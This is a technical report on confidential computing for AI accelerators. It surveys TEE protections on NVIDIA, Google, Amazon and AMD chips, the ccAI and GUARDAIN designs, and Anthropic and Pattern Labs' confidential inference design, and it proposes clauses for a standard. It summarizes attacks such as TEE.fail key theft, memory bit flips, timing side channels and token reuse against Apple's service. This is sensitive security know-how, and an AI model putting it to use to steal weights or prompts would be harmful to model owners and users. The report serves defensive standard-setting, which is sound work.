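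In the confidential modes NVIDIA has described, a GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, which keeps other customers from hammering its memory. Untrusted code inside that virtual machine can still hammer it. An H100's firewall wouldn't detect the damage, because it blocks access from outside and a flipped bit involves no such access.

### Timing and shared resources

When two customers share a piece of hardware, one can sometimes use small delays to infer what the other is doing. Lin and colleagues cite such leaks through the links between NVIDIA GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a leak through the host's memory. An attacker on the host has other clues too, such as the transfer times that Gu and colleagues observed on an H100.

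Slow leaks threaten keys far more than weights. At 1,000 bits per second, the 400 GB model would take about a century to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. This calculation doesn't apply to leaks that expose memory contents more directly. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

Users' prompts may be at greater risk than the weights. A language model accesses memory in a regular pattern as it generates each token, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that another tenant might be able to observe this pattern even when the model runs in a TEE. That tenant could then count the tokens and learn the length of an answer. The survey calls leaks specific to language models in TEEs an open problem that nobody has studied systematically, so the shortage of published attacks is weak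 evidence that these systems are safe.

### The dispute over physical attackers

Intel and AMD design their server TEEs for data centers and leave physical security to the operator. This is defensible because a well-run data center controls who opens its servers, and a CPU that resisted every physical attack would be slower and more expensive. When researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system was one of the targets, replied that the researchers had attacked a lab instance and that its production system restricts operators to prevent such attacks.

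The case fails when the operator is the suspected attacker. A cloud provider employs the technicians and controls the host's operating system, so it needs only $1,000 worth of equipment to carry out the TEE.fail attack. A developer who rents accelerators from an unfamiliar company, or in a country whose government could coerce the operator, relies on protection that the CPU makers say they do not offer.

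The parts of a confidential GPU server also differ in which attacks they can withstand. According to Chrapek and colleagues, NVIDIA's encryption of PCIe traffic stops physical attackers as well as the hypervisor. But the same server keeps the virtual machine's secrets in memory modules that a physical attacker can tap. A buyer who reads only the GPU's documentation could easily overestimate how well the whole server is protected.

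Since TEE.fail, some deployments have begun to check where a machine is. According to Chuang and colleagues, they verify that it belongs to a known cloud or accept only CPUs on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* propose such schemes. These would stop a stranger from joining a network using a tampered server at home, but an approved data center with dishonest staff would still pass the checks.

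### Clauses for a standard

The attacks suggest seven clauses for an accelerator standard:

1. **Attacker and scope.** Vendors say whether each product resists a user of the model, another tenant, an administrator of the host, a technician with a few minutes at an open server, and a laboratory with unlimited time. A GPU vendor also lists the CPU protections that its own claims depend on.

2. **Memory.** Main memory that holds keys or weights needs encryption that changes with every write, and the CPU has to detect altered or replayed data. HBM has no slot for an interposer, so the first requirement could be looser there, but the accelerator should still detect altered data.

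3. **Error correction.** The accelerator stops a program before it can use data with an uncorrectable error. On the A6000, the program ran for about 10 more milliseconds, which was enough for the attack. Operators keep ECC and the IOMMU on and investigate sudden increases in errors. Only administrators can read the error counts, because attackers can use them to find weak cells.

4. **Clearing memory.** The control sketched earlier for SC-4 requires clearing after a crash. Since an attacker may be able to crash a GPU every hour, the chip should do this automatically during the reset, before it accepts any new work.

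5. **Revocation.** The verifier checks for revoked CPU and GPU keys before every release of a model's key. Thieves don't report the keys they steal, so the broker should also accept only chips on the owner's list and raise an alarm if one chip appears in two places.

6. **Physical protection.** Operators seal servers whose memory encryption is deterministic and record every opening, in addition to the physical protection that RAND demands. After an unexplained opening, attesting the server again is not enough, because a stolen key would still pass. The owner of the weights should treat that CPU's keys as leaked.

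7. **Deadlines.** Vendors publish new reference values on the same day as a security patch, and brokers adopt them at once for flaws that expose weights or keys, and within perhaps two weeks for others. NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on April 29, 2026 and issued its notice 114 days later, so the standard should also limit how long customers wait for interim advice. Some flaws have no patch, and the machine in the TEE.fail attack was "UpToDate" throughout. Verifiers therefore need a separate status for machines that are fully patched but have a known weakness, so that a broker can refuse them or insist on physical protection.

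## TPUs, Trainium, AMD and other accelerators: protection without a common design

A developer that, like Anthropic, runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as on GPUs cannot rely on NVIDIA's protections alone. Jang surveyed the vendors' public documents in early 2026 and found on-chip confidential computing only at NVIDIA. Later documents from Google and Amazon do not change this finding, although both companies claim strong protection by other means.

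### Google's TPUs

*Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a chip conference presentation on Google's seventh-generation TPU, includes a slide headed "Confidential Computing Support". The slide lists a root of trust on the chip, secure boot, secure test and debug, and two PCIe features. The first, Data Object Exchange, is a mailbox for messages between a host and a device. The second, Component Measurement and Authentication, uses that mailbox to check the device's identity and firmware. The features on the slide help establish which chip is present and what it is running, but none of them encrypts the chip's memory or stops the host from reading it.

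The heading may have misled people. Jang had read two blog posts suggesting that Ironwood supported confidential computing, but a Google representative told her in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support it, and that more demand might put it on the roadmap.

A month later, Google made a bigger claim in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs for phone features. The service uses a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth-generation Trillium chip onwards, whose security Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE". Administrators cannot open a command line on these machines, and servers attest to one another before they exchange users' data. Google also mentions memory encryption as a defense against physical theft of data, but the only TEE it names is AMD's, in the CPU, and it does not say that the TPU's HBM is encrypted.

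Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarize the 100-person-day review in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but cannot protect them against Google itself. A central Google system called Borg Prime decides which servers are genuine, so Google could have it approve a modified server that copies users' data elsewhere.

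A chip's designer unavoidably has this power, as Anderson and colleagues argue, because it could build a leak into the chip. But the designer doesn't also have to run the verifier. Google already separates the two roles in another product, Confidential Space. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Confidential Space customers can have Intel's attestation service check the environment before it receives any keys. For Private AI Compute, Google publishes hashes of the software it runs, and in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

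The design also solves an easier problem than that of a developer renting TPUs. Google owns the Gemini weights, the chips and the data centers, so it only has to keep users' data from its own staff. A developer renting TPUs also wants to keep its weights from Google's staff, and needs evidence of that protection that it can verify independently. Google's paper does not describe the hardened platform as available to cloud customers. The confidential computing products that Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel or AMD CPUs. The part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute that now runs on Google's cloud also uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell.

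### Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct

Amazon Web Services (AWS) tries to remove all operator access. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says nobody at AWS has any way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. The hypervisor has no command line, separate cards handle storage and networking, and a Nitro Security Chip on the server blocks unauthorized changes to firmware. In 2026 AWS added software that isolates virtual machines from each other, and supported it with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

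The proof is unusually strong evidence that virtual machines are kept separate, but it would not reveal a flaw in an accelerator's firmware or a tap on a link between two accelerators. Wilson writes that AWS enforces confidentiality across "AI accelerators by design", without naming Trainium or explaining how. AWS encrypts the memory of every instance on its newer CPUs, but this protects the weights only until they are sent to the accelerator.

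In April 2024, AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS's second generation of Trainium would support an "end-to-end encrypted flow". AWS has since moved on to Trainium3, but Jang found no documentation of on-chip memory encryption in Trainium, and Wilson's presentation does not mention the promised encrypted flow.

Since 2025, AWS customers have been able to verify which software a virtual machine is running before releasing the key to their weights. This matches the key-release pattern in NIST's prototype and has the same gap. Neither Jang nor Wilson describes any evidence signed by a Trainium chip.

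AMD's Instinct GPUs depend on the CPU for confidential computing. According to Jang, they can join a confidential virtual machine through AMD's SEV-TIO extension but have no secure enclave of their own. She did not survey Microsoft's Maia, so a buyer would have to ask Microsoft directly about these protections.

| | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | On the chip (August 2025) | On the server (June 2026) | No details in Jang's survey |
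| Secure boot | Yes (August 2025) | Server firmware protected (June 2026) | No details in Jang's survey |
| Encryption of the accelerator's memory | Not documented (early 2026) | Not documented (early 2026) | No secure enclave on the GPU (early 2026) |
| Encryption of links | Between servers in Private AI Compute (November 2025); between chips, not documented | Promised for Trainium2 (April 2024); delivery not documented | PCIe link to the CPU, through SEV-TIO (early 2026) |
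| Attestation to outsiders | Outside inspection planned (November 2025) | Software on the virtual machine (June 2026) | Through the CPU's TEE (early 2026) |

A security feature that is not documented may still exist. Google and Amazon build TPUs and Trainium chips mainly for their own data centers, so they have less reason than NVIDIA to publish a manual. Whether an undocumented feature exists hardly matters to a relying party, because a key broker cannot check a feature that the vendor does not describe.

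### How a CPU's TEE admits an accelerator

SEV-TIO and Intel's equivalent, TDX Connect, both build on the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). The PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, wrote it so that confidential virtual machines could work with devices from any maker. Admission goes roughly as follows:

1. The host assigns the accelerator to a confidential virtual machine. The CPU still blocks the accelerator from that machine's private memory.
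2. A trusted component on the CPU's side authenticates the accelerator and collects its firmware measurements. On Intel this component is the TDX module, and on AMD it is firmware on a separate security processor. Both use SPDM, as NVIDIA's GPUs do.
3. The CPU and the accelerator agree on keys for PCIe's own link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Hardware at each end then encrypts the contents of every packet with AES-GCM, and detects packets that someone has altered, replayed or reordered.
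4. The accelerator locks its configuration. If the host later changes a locked setting, the accelerator goes into an error state and stops working on the virtual machine's data.
5. The virtual machine examines the measurements and a report on the locked configuration. If it accepts them, the CPU lets the accelerator read and write the machine's private memory directly.

The last step makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. On NVIDIA's current systems, CPU software does the encryption, which slows transfers. IDE also moves this work into hardware designed to keep up with the link. An eavesdropper can normally still read the packet headers, which reveal addresses and sizes.

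IDE protects the weights until they reach the accelerator's port. The accelerator then decrypts them and, if it has no memory encryption, stores them unencrypted in HBM. TDISP requires the accelerator to keep other parties away from that data, but lets the chip's maker choose the method. An accelerator with poorly written firmware could pass all five steps and still expose the weights.

Ironwood's published block diagram shows a fast PCIe connection to the host and a second, slower one to what appears to be the server's management controller. Encrypting the host connection does not protect the second one. Ironwood chips also have a separate network through which up to 9,216 of them can address each other's memory directly. The 400 GB model from the earlier example would fit on a single tray of four chips with 192 GB each, but something has to stop the other 9,212 chips from reading it. IDE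 cannot, because it covers only PCIe, and Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy do not explain what does.

TDISP also makes the accelerator's protection depend on the CPU. An attacker with a CPU signing key like those stolen in TEE.fail could impersonate the virtual machine that is supposed to check the accelerator.

### Protecting accelerators that lack the feature

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that TDISP works only if both the server and the accelerator support it, and that most clouds still use accelerators with no confidential computing. It proposes a separate security controller between the PCIe bus and the accelerator. The controller works with a small program in the confidential virtual machine, so neither the accelerator's driver nor the customer's application has to change.

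The controller inspects every packet and treats it in one of four ways. It blocks packets from unauthorized senders. It encrypts and checks packets that carry weights, prompts or results. It leaves commands and register settings readable but verifies that nobody has altered them. It lets routine signals such as interrupts pass straight through. When a job ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory, which is close to what the SC-4 control sketched earlier would require.

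Wang and colleagues built a prototype on a programmable chip and ran language models on three NVIDIA GPUs, a Tenstorrent processor and an Enflame GPU. They report a performance loss of 0.05% to 5.67%. The range of hardware is the more impressive result because it shows that one design can protect chips whose makers did not plan for it.

Because the weights travel unencrypted over the short connection between the controller and the accelerator, the design puts both in a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors and includes the sensor readings in the attestation evidence. This helps protect against a technician who has a few minutes at an open server, a threat that most of the commercial designs do not cover. But the protection still depends on trusting the accelerator's firmware, and a chip without its own root of trust can offer only software-based attestation, which is much easier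 to fake. A PCIe filter also cannot inspect traffic on a separate link such as NVLink.

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, go further and remove the CPU from the trusted computing base. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), so that it protects the weights even if an attacker controls the entire host. The model's owner and the user each agree on a key with the NPU. The rest proceeds in this order:

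1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the NPU's HBM.
2. When the host gives the command to run the model, the NPU first cuts off the host's access to that memory.
3. The NPU checks that the host has not tampered with the list of operations.
4. It decrypts the weights and data in place and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, and only then lets the host collect it.

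The check in step 3 is needed because a hostile host wouldn't have to read the memory. It could add an operation that copies the weights into the answer. The owner of the model therefore computes an authentication code for each operation's program *B*ᵢ with the secret key *K*ₘ, and then one for the whole sequence:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ₘ, *B*ᵢ)

*T* = MAC(*K*ₘ, *t*₁ ‖ *t*₂ ‖ … ‖ *t*ₙ)

If the host adds, removes or reorders an operation, the NPU computes a different *T* and refuses to run the model.

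The measured slowdown is tiny for realistic models. With an input of about 2,000 tokens, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters ran 0.028% slower. A model with only 125 million parameters ran 0.91% slower at that length and 16% slower with a 50-token input, because fixed delays again take up a larger share of the runtime in short jobs. The slowdown is probably small partly because the host sends the whole list of operations at once, which avoids the per-kernel delay that slows NVIDIA's confidential mode.

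This design would have withstood the TEE.fail attack, since a stolen Intel or AMD key cannot decrypt data encrypted for the NPU. It closely resembles OpenAI's proposal to encrypt weights for particular chips. However, Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, leave the model's structure visible to the host, and offer only an informal security analysis. Three of the four researchers work at Huawei, which makes the chip.

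GUARDAIN's greatest limitation is that it protects only one NPU at a time. An Ascend 910A has 32 GB of memory, so the 400 GB model would need at least 13. The links between these chips carry 480 gigabits (60 GB) per second, while the NPU's processor cores can encrypt at most 6.1 GB per second. Encrypting the links on those cores would therefore slow them to about a tenth of their speed, and the researchers accept that a multi-chip version needs dedicated encryption hardware. A firmware update cannot add this hardware to a finished chip, which is a good reason to announce a standard's requirements for links well before enforcing them.

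### What Caliptra and the IETF standardize

These designs could already share some parts. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own processors. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes its use in CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. Caliptra gives each chip a unique identity, measures the firmware and configuration, and signs the measurements with a protected key. Google prefers a root of trust inside the chip because an attacker can tamper with the wires that lead to an external one.

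Caliptra would let a verifier check a TPU and a GPU in much the same way, and outsiders can inspect its design for flaws. It does not encrypt HBM or block access by the host. A chip with a correctly implemented Caliptra block could accurately report that it has no protection for weights, and a broker would have to be configured to refuse it on that basis.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardizes how such reports are exchanged. Its attestation architecture defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party. The Entity Attestation Token is a signed format for the evidence, with standard fields for items such as the hardware model, the software version and whether debugging is enabled. It can contain a separate section for each component, which suits a server with several accelerators. Related formats describe the reference values that a vendor publishes and the result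 that a verifier passes on. Kostal and colleagues' proposal adapts the format for results.

A shared format lets a broker find the firmware version, but it doesn't establish which versions are safe, what a vendor's 64 measurements cover, or whether "affirming" deserves any trust. Vendors have to use a profile to answer these questions for each chip.

### Common requirements and vendor profiles

A NIST text could divide the material like this:

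| Subject | The same for every accelerator | In the vendor's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each chip has its own key, which software cannot read, and a certificate that outsiders can check | Caliptra or the vendor's own root of trust |
| Evidence | A signed token gives the firmware version, debug status and protection mode | What each measurement covers, with reference values |
| Access from the host | The host cannot read or change decrypted weights | A firewall as on the H100, removal of access as in GUARDAIN, or an external controller as in ccAI |
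| Memory | The vendor names the attackers that the memory resists | Encryption, or access control combined with packaging |
| Links | No weights or user data cross an exposed link unencrypted | Which links the chip has, and which of them lie inside a sealed enclosure |
| Management connections | They cannot reach the weights while a model is loaded | A list of every such connection, including debug ports |

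The left-hand requirements mostly describe outcomes, and there is a strong case for this approach. Requiring TDISP would exclude GUARDAIN, which trusts less of the host than any TDISP system, and ccAI, which is designed to protect chips that cannot support TDISP. It would also admit an accelerator that encrypts its PCIe connection but not its links to neighboring accelerators. Requiring HBM encryption would exclude the H100.

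However, a vendor can claim an outcome that customers have no way to test, such as "comparable to a typical TEE". Each outcome therefore needs a test that an outsider can run or repeat. For access from the host, an assessor could adapt the pattern test sketched for SC-4 and search from the host through every connection in the vendor's profile. Gu and colleagues' scan of the H100's registers shows that such a test is practical. A vendor that lets no outsider run the test should not be able to claim the outcome.

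NIST should name specific protocols where products from different companies have to work together. A developer with weights on three kinds of chip cannot reasonably maintain three key brokers, and a broker cannot read a token in a format it was not built to support. NIST could require the IETF's formats for evidence and results, and TDISP for any accelerator whose vendor relies on the CPU's TEE to protect it. It could leave everything inside the chip to the vendor.

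Suppose the developer of the 400 GB model wrote a single policy like this today, requiring signed evidence from every accelerator and encryption on every link between them. Eight B200s in NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode could probably satisfy it. TPUs could not, because Google doesn't share their attestation evidence outside the company. Based on published information, Trainium could not either, because AWS attests the virtual machine's software and documents no signature from the chip. The developer would have to keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, accept a contractual promise from the cloud provider, or build its own way to extend protection from a CPU's TEE to an accelerator without a TEE.

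## Anthropic's confidential inference design: hosting a model on untrusted machines

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, covers the last of these options, extending a CPU's TEE to an accelerator that lacks one. It also covers the other parts of running a model on someone else's machines. The companies present a reference design and do not claim that Anthropic serves its Claude models this way.

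### An attacker who controls the host

The design involves the same three parties as the earlier hospital example: a data owner (the hospital), a model owner (the developer) and a service provider (the cloud operator). Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server the TEE runs on, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the other two as attackers.

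A service can protect data, the model, or both. A hospital that uses a freely downloadable model only needs protection for its data. A developer whose proprietary model answers questions about public documents may only need protection for the model. Model protection covers the architecture and weights, while data protection covers prompts, answers, documents the service retrieves, and context it caches.

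Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat letting the hospital inspect the program that handles its records as an optional part of data protection. If the hospital can't inspect the program, it has to trust the developer, because the program could secretly send the records elsewhere even while running in a genuine TEE.

The design also relies on the operator to guarantee that the hardware's root of trust is sound, which is a problem when the operator may be the attacker. On a server with Intel TDX, the developer can at least rely on Intel. AWS designs both the Nitro hardware and the hypervisor that isolates its enclaves, so its attestation gives much less assurance to a developer who distrusts AWS.

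### One prompt from the hospital to the answer

Suppose the hospital uses the full design, which protects both the data and the model, on a server with a confidential GPU. The program inside the TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the enclave program, has already passed attestation and received the key to the weights.

| Step | What happens | Who can read the prompt or answer |
|---|---|---|
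| 1 | The hospital's software checks the enclave's attestation and takes a public key from it | The hospital |
| 2 | The software encrypts the prompt for the enclave and sends it to the operator | The hospital; the operator sees the sender's address, the time and the size |
| 3 | A program on the host passes the ciphertext through a fixed tunnel into the enclave | The hospital; the host can delay or drop the message |
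| 4 | The enclave program decrypts the prompt in the CPU's protected memory | The enclave program and every library it includes |
| 5 | The enclave program encrypts the prompt again for the GPU, which decrypts it | The enclave program and the GPU; the host sees ciphertext |
| 6 | The GPU computes the answer from the unencrypted prompt and weights | The GPU, and anyone who can get past its protection |
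| 7 | The answer returns to the enclave program, which encrypts it for the hospital | The enclave program and the hospital; the operator sees the size and timing |

The decrypted weights also stay within the enclave program and the GPU. The developer has its own copy of the weights but cannot read the prompt at any step, provided the enclave program does only what it should.

In a simpler version, the operator decrypts the prompt before passing it to the enclave. The enclave still protects the model, but the operator can read every prompt and answer. The hospital's connection to the service is encrypted in both versions, so a contract that only requires "encryption in transit" would permit either. A standard should require the provider to state where decryption takes place.

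Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of scope. For the 400 GB model, step 6 runs on at least five accelerators, so the operator would also have to protect the data passing between them.

### Native protection or a bridge

The GPU that received the prompt above has native support, meaning that the chip has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. This approach has two versions. In the one in the table, the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so both need a TEE. In the other, which GUARDAIN uses, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU just forwards ciphertext.

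The alternative is a bridge, which attaches an accelerator without its own TEE to the one on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to build it:

- Hardware lets only the TEE reach the accelerator. For example, only the CPU cores reserved for the TEE may use the PCIe connection. The TEE writes prompts and weights to memory that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes answers to memory that only the TEE can read.
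- The operator assigns the accelerator to a confidential virtual machine and treats the whole machine as the TEE. This needs no special handling, but it adds the guest operating system and its services to the trusted computing base.

The paper concedes that a bridge is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted and some side-channel attacks may work. Access rules stop software on the host from reading that data, but they don't stop a recording device in the PCIe slot, which could capture all 400 GB of the model as it loads.

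Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the accelerator in a bridge also needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to switch off debugging. A chip with all of these would already be close to having a TEE, so the bridge saves less work than it first appears to. The bridge also needs some proof of the chip's identity, or the TEE could send the weights to a rogue card. TDISP and ccAI both add the missing encryption on PCIe. A standard could accept bridges that use such encryption and allow unencrypted connections only inside a sealed enclosure.

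### Provisioning the model

Before uploading the model, the developer encrypts its weights and architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that files this large can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. AES-GCM, for instance, allows at most about 68.7 GB in a single message. The 400 GB model therefore needs at least six separately encrypted pieces (400 / 68.7 ≈ 5.8), each with a different nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key). Reusing a nonce could reveal relationships between the pieces and let an attacker forge new ones.

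The developer then has to decide where to run the key management system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's key service | Convenient, often with built-in support for attestation | The operator, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account, can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own machine | Out of the cloud operator's reach | The developer must secure a service reachable over the network and check attestation correctly |
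| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, especially where the TEE has no permanent storage |

The first option fits poorly with a threat model that treats the operator as an attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the third option. If the TEE has no permanent storage, the key service has to run continuously and hold the key in memory. A power failure would destroy the key, so the developer needs several machines running the service or another protected copy of the weights.

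They also suggest keeping the key system offline except when a machine has to load the weights. This would work well for a dangerous model on a few stable servers. But a large service replaces failed hardware daily or even hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and would have to bring the key system online so often that taking it offline in between would add little security.

None of this protects copies that already exist unencrypted. If a model needs the strongest protection, the developer should either destroy the unencrypted originals on its training servers after provisioning or run the last stages of training inside a TEE so that no such copy ever exists.

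### Building the enclave program

The enclave program loads whatever model it receives, so it contains none of the developer's weights or keys and all three parties can inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either sharing the source code between the developer and the operator or publishing it. Publishing it also lets the hospital check what happens to its records.

Whoever compiles a program can add something to it that reading the source code would not reveal. A reproducible build lets others check for this, because anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same file. One party publishes its build, and the others build the program themselves and compare hashes. Compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the image for the TEE must all be reproducible. A timestamp recorded at any of these stages would change the hash even if nobody had tampered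 with anything.

Building twice also exposes malicious code inserted on one build machine, but it can miss malicious code added by a compromised compiler that both machines download. This danger is realistic, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference demonstration in which software for building SGX enclaves fetched its tools over an unencrypted connection. At least one builder should therefore obtain and verify its tools independently.

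If builds are not reproducible, specialists can use binary analysis to compare the compiled program with its source code, or the parties can use a program that a third party has built and checked. Both require more trust than comparing two hashes. A smaller image is easier to check by any of these methods, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

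### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks are flaws in the components that every such system relies on, such as a CPU that leaks its signing key, a hypervisor that fails to isolate virtual machines, or a broken cipher. Introduced risks come from how a particular operator or developer designs, builds or configures the service. TEE.fail is a systemic risk. The release policy in NIST's prototype, which accepted outdated firmware, would be an introduced risk if someone copied it into a real service.

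The distinction between introduced and systemic risks helps decide who has to act. An assessor can look for introduced risks in each deployment by trying to obtain the key from a machine in debug mode, or by starting an enclave program that the developer has withdrawn. Inspecting one deployment cannot rule out an undiscovered flaw in Intel's CPUs. For systemic risks, a standard has to require disclosure, patches and revocation from vendors, and ask operators to limit the damage from a single failed component.

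Some failures belong to both categories. If the developer patches a flaw in the enclave program but leaves the old version in the key policy, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and class it as an introduced risk, though the attack could depend on a systemic flaw in a component of the old version.

### Confidential containers

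Many companies run software in containers managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and moves applications across a group of servers. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, puts each pod (Kubernetes' smallest unit, one or more containers) into its own small confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has built a reference architecture based on it for confidential GPUs and CPUs with TEEs. The guest operating system includes only what the application needs, and the virtual machine downloads and unpacks its encrypted container images inside protected memory, so their contents are never exposed to the host.

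NVIDIA aims this arrangement at model vendors whose customers want to run a model in their own data center or cloud account. The developer keeps control of the model's keys, and the customer controls the inputs, outputs and telemetry. In the running example, the hospital would own the server. Its records are safer there, but the developer cannot control who opens the server that holds the weights. The physical attacks described earlier matter more here than in a large commercial cloud.

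NVIDIA says administrative debugging tools on the host cannot expose the contents of the virtual machine. However, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an administrator of the Kubernetes cluster can use an ordinary maintenance command, *kubectl exec*, to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act there as its most powerful user. The two accounts probably differ because of configuration. NVIDIA's architecture provides for policies that restrict the cluster's requests to the virtual machine, and such a policy could block the command. If so, omitting the policy is an introduced risk, and a standard should require a test for it.

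### EnclaveX and its measurements

Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX releases secrets to the application instead of to the virtual machine. The virtual machine and its GPU first attest to a key service, which runs in its own TEE. The key service then gives a signing key to a module in the guest operating system. When the inference program starts, the module measures it and signs the measurement. The key service checks the signed measurement before sending the program its decryption key, so an administrator who opens a session in the virtual machine cannot simply request the key.

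The researchers tested EnclaveX with an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H200. Their main baseline was a confidential virtual machine without EnclaveX. EnclaveX caused no measurable slowdown because it relies on the virtual machine's memory encryption and adds none of its own. For the same reason, the decrypted weights remain in memory that the guest operating system can reach. EnclaveX disables memory dumps to keep the administrator from copying the weights, but an administrator who found another way to read the program's memory could still get them.

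Schambach and colleagues also compared the confidential setup with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU. As they increased the batch from 1 to 64 requests, the throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0%. The increase in the time between tokens fell from 73.9% to 35.2%. A step that takes 35.2% longer reduces throughput by only

1 − 1 / 1.352 = 26%

so they probably calculated the 35.0% relative to the slower setup. Even 26% is far above the 4% to 8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured on an H100, although the penalty shrank with batch size in both studies.

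Attesting the CPU and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds. The reported standard deviation for the second figure, 0.1508 seconds, is impossible, because the standard deviation of 100 non-negative measurements can be at most ten times their unrounded mean, or 0.147 seconds. This is probably a misprint and matters much less than the shortcuts in the test. The machine was a pre-production model, so the researchers skipped the standard check of Intel's signature. They also skipped the GPU measurements that the verifier didn't recognize, installed the module's signing key by hand and ran the verifier on the same host. The results suggest that attesting an application adds little time, but they don't show that the complete attestation chain works.

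The threat model includes an attacker who probes the memory, but the prototype depends on Intel TDX. An attacker who stole a key as in TEE.fail could therefore forge the evidence that the application's measurement relies on.

### Apple's deployed service

Apple has run a private inference service for its phones and computers since 2024, at first using only servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device encrypts each request directly for a small group of servers, after checking that their software appears in a public log. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, so an attacker who has compromised one server cannot easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. The server deletes the request after answering.

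Google's Private AI Compute uses a longer chain of trust. The user's device verifies a front-end server, which verifies the back-end servers, including those with TPUs. This makes the back-end servers easier to change, but the device doesn't itself verify the machine that processes its prompt.

Apple's service came closer to the arrangement in the white paper when it expanded to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes running the company's models on servers with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google operates the machines, but only Apple approves the software. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. A stolen Intel signing key alone should therefore not be enough to impersonate a server.

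Apple also treats all the software on the server as part of the trusted computing base, including the host's firmware and operating system, which confidential computing usually tries to exclude. Apple keeps them in and subjects them to inspection because privileged software on the host could use side channels to learn about a TEE it cannot read. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack to make this inspection possible. This design is stronger than relying on the TEE alone, but few developers could persuade a cloud provider to open its host software. When this was announced, Apple still planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview.

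Outside researchers have found differences between Apple's description and its service. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, altered the access tokens on their own devices and observed which requests still succeeded. They could use a "one-time" token two to five times. The servers also accepted another kind of token with its signature erased. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, but the check was apparently switched off in production. These flaws affect who may use the service and did not give the researchers other people's prompts.

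### Approved code and its configuration

A hosting standard should therefore define approved code to include configuration. The evidence a server presents should cover every setting that can disable a check, open a network connection or enable debugging.

The enclave program should also measure the model by hashing the architecture and weights before using them and including the result in its evidence. The program in the white paper can load any model, so its own hash is the same whether it loads the developer's model or a sabotaged copy. If the architecture arrives as executable code, that code could also bypass everything the hospital verified in the loader. The model's hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, and it lets the hospital confirm that it is getting the version it evaluated.

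A standard could require two organizations to independently reproduce a program's build before anyone adds the program to a key policy. Apple publishes its compiled software for inspection, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce its builds and that the programs lack the symbols (names of functions and variables) that make analysis easier. Publishing the software is still far better than publishing only a hash, from which outsiders can learn that a program has changed but not how.

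### Logs and debugging

Operators need logs to keep a service running, but prompts can easily leak through them. Apple removed remote shells and general-purpose logging from its original servers and exports only fields that it specified and reviewed in advance. Google blocks data from leaving through logs, monitoring or crash files unless a policy allows it. A standard should also block data from leaving by default.

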